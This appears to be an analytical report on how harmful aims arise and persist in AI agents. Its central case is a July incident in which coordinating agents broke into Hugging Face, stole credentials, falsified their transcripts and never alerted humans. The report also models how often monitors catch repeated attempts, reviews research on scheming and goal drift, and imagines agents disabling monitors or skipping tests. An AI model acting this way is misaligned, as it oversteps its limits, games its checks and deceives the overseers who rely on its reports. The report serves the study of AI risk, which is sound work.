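These probabilities are invented, but they show why a message board can matter more than a large number of agents. The July attack fits this pattern well. One agent found credentials, another ran the first commands, and each result was available to hundreds of others within minutes or hours. The first credentials for Hugging Face's live systems were on the board 26 minutes after the first private data came out.

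Real agents share less efficiently than this. Some duplicated each other's work or overwrote each other's files. One proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied. Another persuaded several agents to hurry because it expected a wave of resets that never came. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

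The table also relies on the assumption that a lone agent has only a 10% chance of making each discovery. A more capable model with an 80% chance at each would make all four alone 41% of the time. The July attack is therefore evidence about what one generation of models gained from working together, but it doesn't set a limit on what a later model could do alone.

### How complete the record is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI examining a period that OpenAI chose, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything they read dates from 7 July or later. They didn't investigate the earlier training runs, or whether the agents attacked targets unrelated to Hugging Face. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of May and June.

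OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it removed, among other things, the size of the agents' budgets and details of the resets. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, nothing missing was important to their conclusions. But the budgets are some of the most useful numbers for judging how much a single run can do, and without them only minimum run lengths are available.

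The evidence became much more complete during the investigation. OpenAI's replication of the investigators' analysis suggested that the first set of about 285 transcripts held only around 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of what happened on the board. The investigators discovered only on their last visit that some agents had successfully falsified their transcripts. They also had to estimate the times of most individual actions. Where they could check their estimates, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours, so a few of the times in their account could be badly wrong.

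The investigators' heavy use of AI is a bigger problem. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could verify. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, since agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They also worry that it exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. If it did, the collective milestones may have been easier to reach than they look, and a single run may be able to achieve more than the account implies.

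We would learn more from an experiment with lone agents than from further reading. The investigators couldn't run one on the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the attack. Outsiders also don't have the exact prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, because OpenAI's report leaves it out (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues do say that the agents were instructed to use only the intended weakness.

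### Many runs that never communicate

A company can also face many attempts from agents that aren't cooperating. If thousands of agents work on its systems and a few try something harmful, those few don't need to know about each other. Each attempt has to succeed within a single run, but the company is harmed if any one of them succeeds.

If each run has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

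1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. No agent needs to have a lasting goal, share notes with other runs or outlive its own run.

Failed attempts can give the company a warning, however. Suppose that the runs take place one after another, and that each failure has a 5% chance of being noticed, after which the company stops all further attempts. Each run then ends in one of three ways. It succeeds (1%), it fails and someone notices (4.95%), or it fails unnoticed (94.05%) and the next run begins. Unnoticed failures only postpone the outcome, so the chance of success before the company steps in is

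p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

where d is the chance that someone notices a failure. Here that is 0.01 ÷ 0.0595, or about 17%. On average the series is over after 17 runs, so it hardly matters that 300 were available. When d is very small, the limit of 300 runs does matter, and the table takes it into account:

| Chance that someone notices a failure | Chance of success within 300 runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
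| 0.1% | 88% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |

Even a fairly poor monitor helps a lot if people act on what it finds. In this example, a monitor that misses 19 failures out of 20 cuts the chance of success from 95% to 17%. But once the monitor catches one run, the company has to stop all the others before they finish. If 300 agents run at the same time and all finish before anyone responds to the first alarm, the chance goes back to 95%. OpenAI's agents were running in parallel in July, and most of those involved in the attack had stopped before the company knew about it.

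These figures assume that the runs are independent, but runs of the same model may not be. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. In July, two agents invented personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, apparently without one copying the other. Agents also understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense, perhaps because the sender and the reader were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. Many attempts had already failed to solve ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks, so one more attempt at a task would add very little, whether or not the task was impossible.

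Suppose that the 1% is an average over different targets, and that agents succeed 10% of the time against one target in ten and never against the rest. Then 300 runs against a single randomly chosen target have only about a 10% chance of producing a success, because nine targets in ten can't be breached however many runs are made. If each run picks a target at random instead, the chance is about 95%. Repeated runs are therefore more dangerous when agents can spread them over many companies than when they all target the same one.

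Similar behaviour can also help the attackers, because a monitor that misses one copy of a model may miss all of them. Suppose the 5% chance of detecting a failure is also an average, and the monitor detects 10% of failures if the model uses one kind of approach and none if it uses another. If all copies use the same kind, and the two kinds are equally likely, the chance of success within 300 runs is about 52%, compared with 17% if the monitor detects 5% of failures of both kinds.

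## Whether a harmful aim must last, and does last, for a whole run

When a few agents among thousands attempt something harmful, each of them must be pursuing something that leads it there. The argument that this needn't be a lasting goal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A single run can complete some catastrophes.
2. To complete one, an agent needs a harmful aim for no longer than that run.
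3. A model without lasting goals can hold a harmful aim for that long.
4. So a model without lasting goals could cause a catastrophe.

A harmful aim here is any aim that leads the agent to do the harm, whether or not the aim itself is to hurt anyone. For example, passing a test is a harmful aim if the agent attacks a company to pass it. A lasting goal is one the model would also act on in other runs.

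The first premise is plausible but unproven. It is strongest for an agent that attacks systems it already has deep access to, and weaker for copied weights, unmonitored deployments and faulty graders, where later runs or a later model have to do the harm.

### How long the aim has to last

The second premise is true, and a harmful aim often needs to last for only part of the run, until the agent takes its final necessary action. An agent that weakens a grader needs the aim for a few minutes of a run that might last all day. An agent that copies weights can start the transfer and then drop the aim. The aim can also change during the run. An agent might get administrator rights to fix a bug and misuse them hours later for some other reason.

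If an agent has a constant chance h of dropping its aim in each hour, the chance that it still has the aim after T hours is

(1 − h)ᵀ

The table applies this to durations from earlier incidents and tests, plus an assumed ten minutes for a small edit.

| Harmful work | Time | Aim survives if h is 1% | If h is 5% | If h is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small edit to a grader | 10 minutes | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |
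| UK AISI's simulated network attack, at four times an expert's speed | 5 hours | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| The spread through Hugging Face's clusters | 13 hours | 88% | 51% | 5% |
| The most serious run at UK AISI | 34.5 hours | 71% | 17% | 0.05% |

Nobody has measured h for a harmful aim, and it is unlikely to be constant. Anthropic's research model, for example, stopped its attack when it identified the company as real. Still, the table shows when a stable aim matters. An agent that usually drops its aims within a few hours could still sabotage safety code, but it would rarely finish an attack that takes more than a day.

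### Goals that reach beyond the episode

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known detailed case for worrying about longer-range goals in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He is mainly concerned with "schemers", models that behave well in training so that they, or other AIs, can gain power later. In his account, a schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the "episode", the span of time over which training directly pushes the model to care about results. Only consequences within that span can affect the model's score and therefore its weights.

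An episode can be longer or shorter than a run. If a company trains the billing agent by scoring its fix as soon as the agent finishes, the episode and the run end at almost the same time. If the company waits a week to see whether the nightly job crashes again, the episode includes both the forty-minute run and that week. If it scores each command only by its immediate result, one run contains dozens of episodes. After training there are only runs, but the model may have learned to pursue results as far ahead as its episodes extended.

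A schemer follows rules that conflict with its goals in return for a payoff after the episode. A model whose goals don't extend beyond the episode has no such payoff to wait for. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. He thinks schemers are worse than the other 75% of cases, partly because they would deliberately pass the tests meant to reveal them, but he doesn't claim that those other cases are safe.

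His argument is compatible with the second premise, because it is about a model that waits for its opportunity, and harm within one run may need no waiting. It does suggest that short-lived aims should be easier to discover. A model whose only aim is to pass its current task has no reason to pass up an opportunity today for a better one next month. If a test offers the same opportunity as real work, the model should take it there too, unless it suspects that doing so would make it fail the task. The July attack fits this fairly well, because OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages in training since May, so there was something to find two months before the attack.

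### Harm that continues through neglect

A model whose goals don't extend past its run also has little reason to start a harm that continues on its own. For example, an agent whose task ends tonight gains nothing from a worm that keeps spreading for the next week. It also gains nothing from copying its weights to an outside server, unless it expects the copy to help it before the task ends.

The other pathways can help more with the current task. Extra agents can try more ideas, and another company's servers may hold useful information. Changing a grader helps most directly, because an agent in training could raise its own score that way. The change would affect every later model trained with that grader, even if the agent was pursuing only one result.

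An agent that doesn't care what happens after its run also has no reason to clean up. It may leave a job running with no end date, or a malicious package in a public registry, because removing it takes effort and does nothing for the task. Harm that continues on its own after such an agent's run would therefore come mostly from neglect. The agent's indifference makes a carefully hidden deployment less likely, since the agent gains nothing from hiding it after the run, but gives much less protection against code that happens to keep working.

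But some agents do care what happens after their run ends. Among the July agents that left programs behind to report on the scorer, Wijk and colleagues found one that recognised it would never see the result and described the work as altruistic. It needed only some concern for the agents still running, not a plan for its own future. So a model with short-lived aims can still care about what happens later, and the absence of self-interest beyond the run is a weaker safeguard than it first appears.

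### Characters that depend on the context

A different account of language models ties their aims to the characters they produce. *Simulators*, an influential 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes a model trained to predict text as being like a simulator of the characters in that text, which can have goals the model itself doesn't share. The model continues a text about a ruthless hacker as that hacker would, but it stops simulating the hacker if the next text describes a careful accountant.

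On this account, a harmful aim can last as long as the context supports the character that has it. That could be a whole run, because everything the agent has written stays in its context and makes it likely to continue as the same character. The account therefore doesn't refute the third premise. However, janus was writing about models trained mainly to predict text. Developers now train agents to finish long tasks, which could give them habits that persist whichever character they take on.

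In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per role. They averaged the model's internal activity for each role and compared the averages. In all three models, the main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the helpful assistant the model normally plays. Lu and colleagues call this direction of variation the assistant axis.

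Artificially pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to identify as something else. Some conversations had a similar effect. Models stayed near their usual character during coding, practical instructions and other bounded tasks, but drifted when users were emotionally vulnerable or demanded that the model reflect on its own workings. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thinking. Keeping its internal activity within a normal range prevented this, and across the experiments the same method reduced harmful or bizarre responses without making the models less capable.

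These results are mildly reassuring about agents, because most of their work resembles coding more than an emotional conversation. But the models are small by current standards, and the experiments used conversations instead of day-long runs with tools. A coding task can also turn into something very different, as on the July message board, where agents urged each other to accept "permadeath" for the sake of the group. Nobody has published measurements of where those agents were on such an axis.

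An agent can also do harm while staying in its usual character. A diligent assistant might break into a company because it wants very much to finish its assignment. Keeping it in character would do little to prevent this, because diligence is part of that character.

### How well agents keep a goal

Other researchers have measured whether agents stick to goals that people give them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models act as portfolio managers in a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails that favoured the other goal, though none directly told it to change.

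The researchers scored drift by comparing each agent's investments under pressure with its investments without pressure. If an agent normally put 80% of its available budget into companies that suited its goal, but only 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, profit-seeking agents scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and emission-cutting agents between 0.25 and 0.37. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers used a prompt to tell the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the alternative.

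Another, harder test required agents to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, even when the first phase had filled more than 90,000 tokens, but it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. The models were generally worse at undoing earlier decisions than at making new ones correctly.

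To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one long message of meaningless repetition. This caused much less drift, so distance from the original instruction probably wasn't the main cause. Drift increased when they filled the history with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies. They concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

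Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its whole history in their context. Several models that had resisted the pressure continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal in that test, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test that involved switching goals.

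They also changed the instruction after 15 quarters, from profits to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept seeking profit. The version with extended reasoning usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. An agent's record of past actions can therefore keep it pursuing an aim after the instruction has changed. If this also applies to harmful work, an agent that has spent three hours breaking into a network might continue partly because that work is in its context.

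UK AISI's sabotage tests give some reason to doubt that models continue harmful patterns as readily as harmless ones. When researchers gave four Claude models histories in which sabotage had already begun, the models continued it in at most 7% of cases. Sabotaging safety research is more obviously wrong than buying shares in the wrong company, and models may break a pattern more readily when they recognise it as harmful. If so, the harmful aims most likely to last are probably those an agent can regard as part of its job.

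A person can also supply the harmful aim, in which case the model needs no lasting goal of its own. Agents drifted less when the prompt was explicit, which suggests that an agent may be unlikely to drift from a harmful goal if a criminal states it clearly and gets past the model's refusals.

All these experiments used goals people had assigned, and none tested a harmful goal a model had formed itself. They were also short. The longest in Arike and colleagues' study ran to somewhat over 100,000 tokens, while the records Wijk and colleagues read were often many millions of tokens long. An agent that keeps to its goal for the first 100,000 tokens may not do so for the next five million. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well as runs grew longer, which is a further reason for caution, especially if an agent forgets a restriction before it forgets the task.

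### Incoherent from one run to the next

If agents become more erratic as they work, long harmful plans might fall apart before anyone has to stop them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of this idea. They asked how much of a model's error comes from consistently doing the same wrong thing, and how much from doing different things on different attempts. They split the error into two parts,

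error = bias² + variance

and defined incoherence as the share that comes from variance.

Two agents might each fail half of a program's tests on average. If one fails the same tests on every attempt, its variance is zero and its incoherence is 0%. If the other fails each test at random half the time, its error is 0.5, of which 0.25 is squared bias and 0.25 is variance, so its incoherence is 50%.

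The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions, and not only because harder tasks take longer. When the researchers compared the shorter and longer halves of the attempts at the same task, the longer half was clearly more incoherent, though about equally successful.

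Larger models were not reliably more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models answered easy questions more coherently and the hardest questions less coherently, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced incoherence, but an agent acting in the world usually can't do this because it can't undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

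This is decent evidence against plans that require the same aim across many runs. It is much weaker evidence about a single run, because the measure compares separate attempts with each other. Suppose the billing agent does its job properly in 999 runs and wipes the company's records in one. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the error is 0.001 and the squared bias is 0.000001, so 99.9% of the error is variance. The agent would count as almost completely incoherent even if it had spent ten hours of that one run working methodically towards the deletion.

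If errors build up as an agent works, a plan that needs a long series of precise steps becomes less likely to succeed, but a destructive mistake may become more likely, and an industrial accident can also be a catastrophe. Agents can correct some errors when they get clear feedback, such as whether a password works, so errors may be less likely to ruin a hacking attempt than a plan that depends on guessing what people will do.

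The study tested models from 2025 on tasks with known correct answers, so its results can't reveal hidden goals. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. The July attack looks more like consistent error, because hundreds of agents converged on the same unwanted aim, although they influenced each other and so weren't independent attempts.

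### What the July agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
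| Infrastructure or credentials to share | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, so the exact numbers could be wrong, but the overall picture is still informative. For about 60 agents, the main reason was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. None of the categories describes a wish to damage Hugging Face. However, two-thirds of the agents wanted credentials or infrastructure for general use, which would help an agent with a worse aim just as much.

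These aims lasted. The agent that took over the founder's notes on 9 July set out to make a passing score look legitimate and to erase the evidence that it had seen the answer improperly. On 11 July it was still working on the problem and was sending other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the test programs. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. Its purpose stayed the same as its methods changed, which is good evidence for the third premise. But hundreds of messages repeating that purpose helped sustain it, so a lone agent might have been less steady.

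Many agents also understood that they weren't supposed to carry out the attack. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found agents stating that it was outside their assignment, and none that concluded it was allowed. One agent justified itself by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

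At least one agent refused to join because it recognised the activity as malicious. Others took part but refused certain actions. One agent held a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It decided not to do so on ethical grounds, but continued to use other stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account. The agent that vetoed this as social engineering was apparently the same one that had found the first Hugging Face credentials and extracted the first private data.

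The agent with the key is a rare example of an agent that could have done damage and chose not to. This is weak evidence of restraint, because deleting the machines wouldn't have helped it learn about the scorer. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse if it had improved their chances.

### An ordinary task, pursued too hard

In July, an ordinary task aim was enough to lead to a serious intrusion, but there are good reasons to think such an aim would usually not lead to anything worse. An agent seeking information can copy it without breaking anything, and destroying a system may cut off the agent's own access. It also rarely needs to attack tens of thousands of machines when one holds the information. Finally, most tasks end, and an agent that has finished its task has no reason to continue.

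That last protection fails if the agent can't tell whether it has finished. The July agents already had answers that would have passed, but they didn't know it, so a limited task became an open-ended search for more access. Tasks such as earning as much money as possible have no natural end even when the agent understands them perfectly.

Sometimes an agent's assigned task is destructive. Evaluators test whether agents can take over simulated industrial equipment, and the agents in Anthropic's tests were online by mistake. If an agent in an industrial test were also online by mistake, it could damage a real plant while trying to do what it was told. In the exercises behind Anthropic's break-ins and the Hugging Face attack, the task was to obtain hidden data, so agents had no similar reason to cause physical damage.

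An agent might also remove a safeguard just to finish its task, for example by switching off a monitor that keeps blocking its commands or changing a test that keeps failing. The company would lose the same protection as if the agent had intended sabotage.

The shortest route to catastrophic harm may require no intrusion. Suppose a company's security software runs on millions of computers, and an agent there is assigned, and permitted, to release an update by the end of the day. One slow test keeps failing, so the agent decides the test is faulty and skips it. If the test was right, the update could crash those computers within the hour, even though the agent only wanted to meet its deadline.
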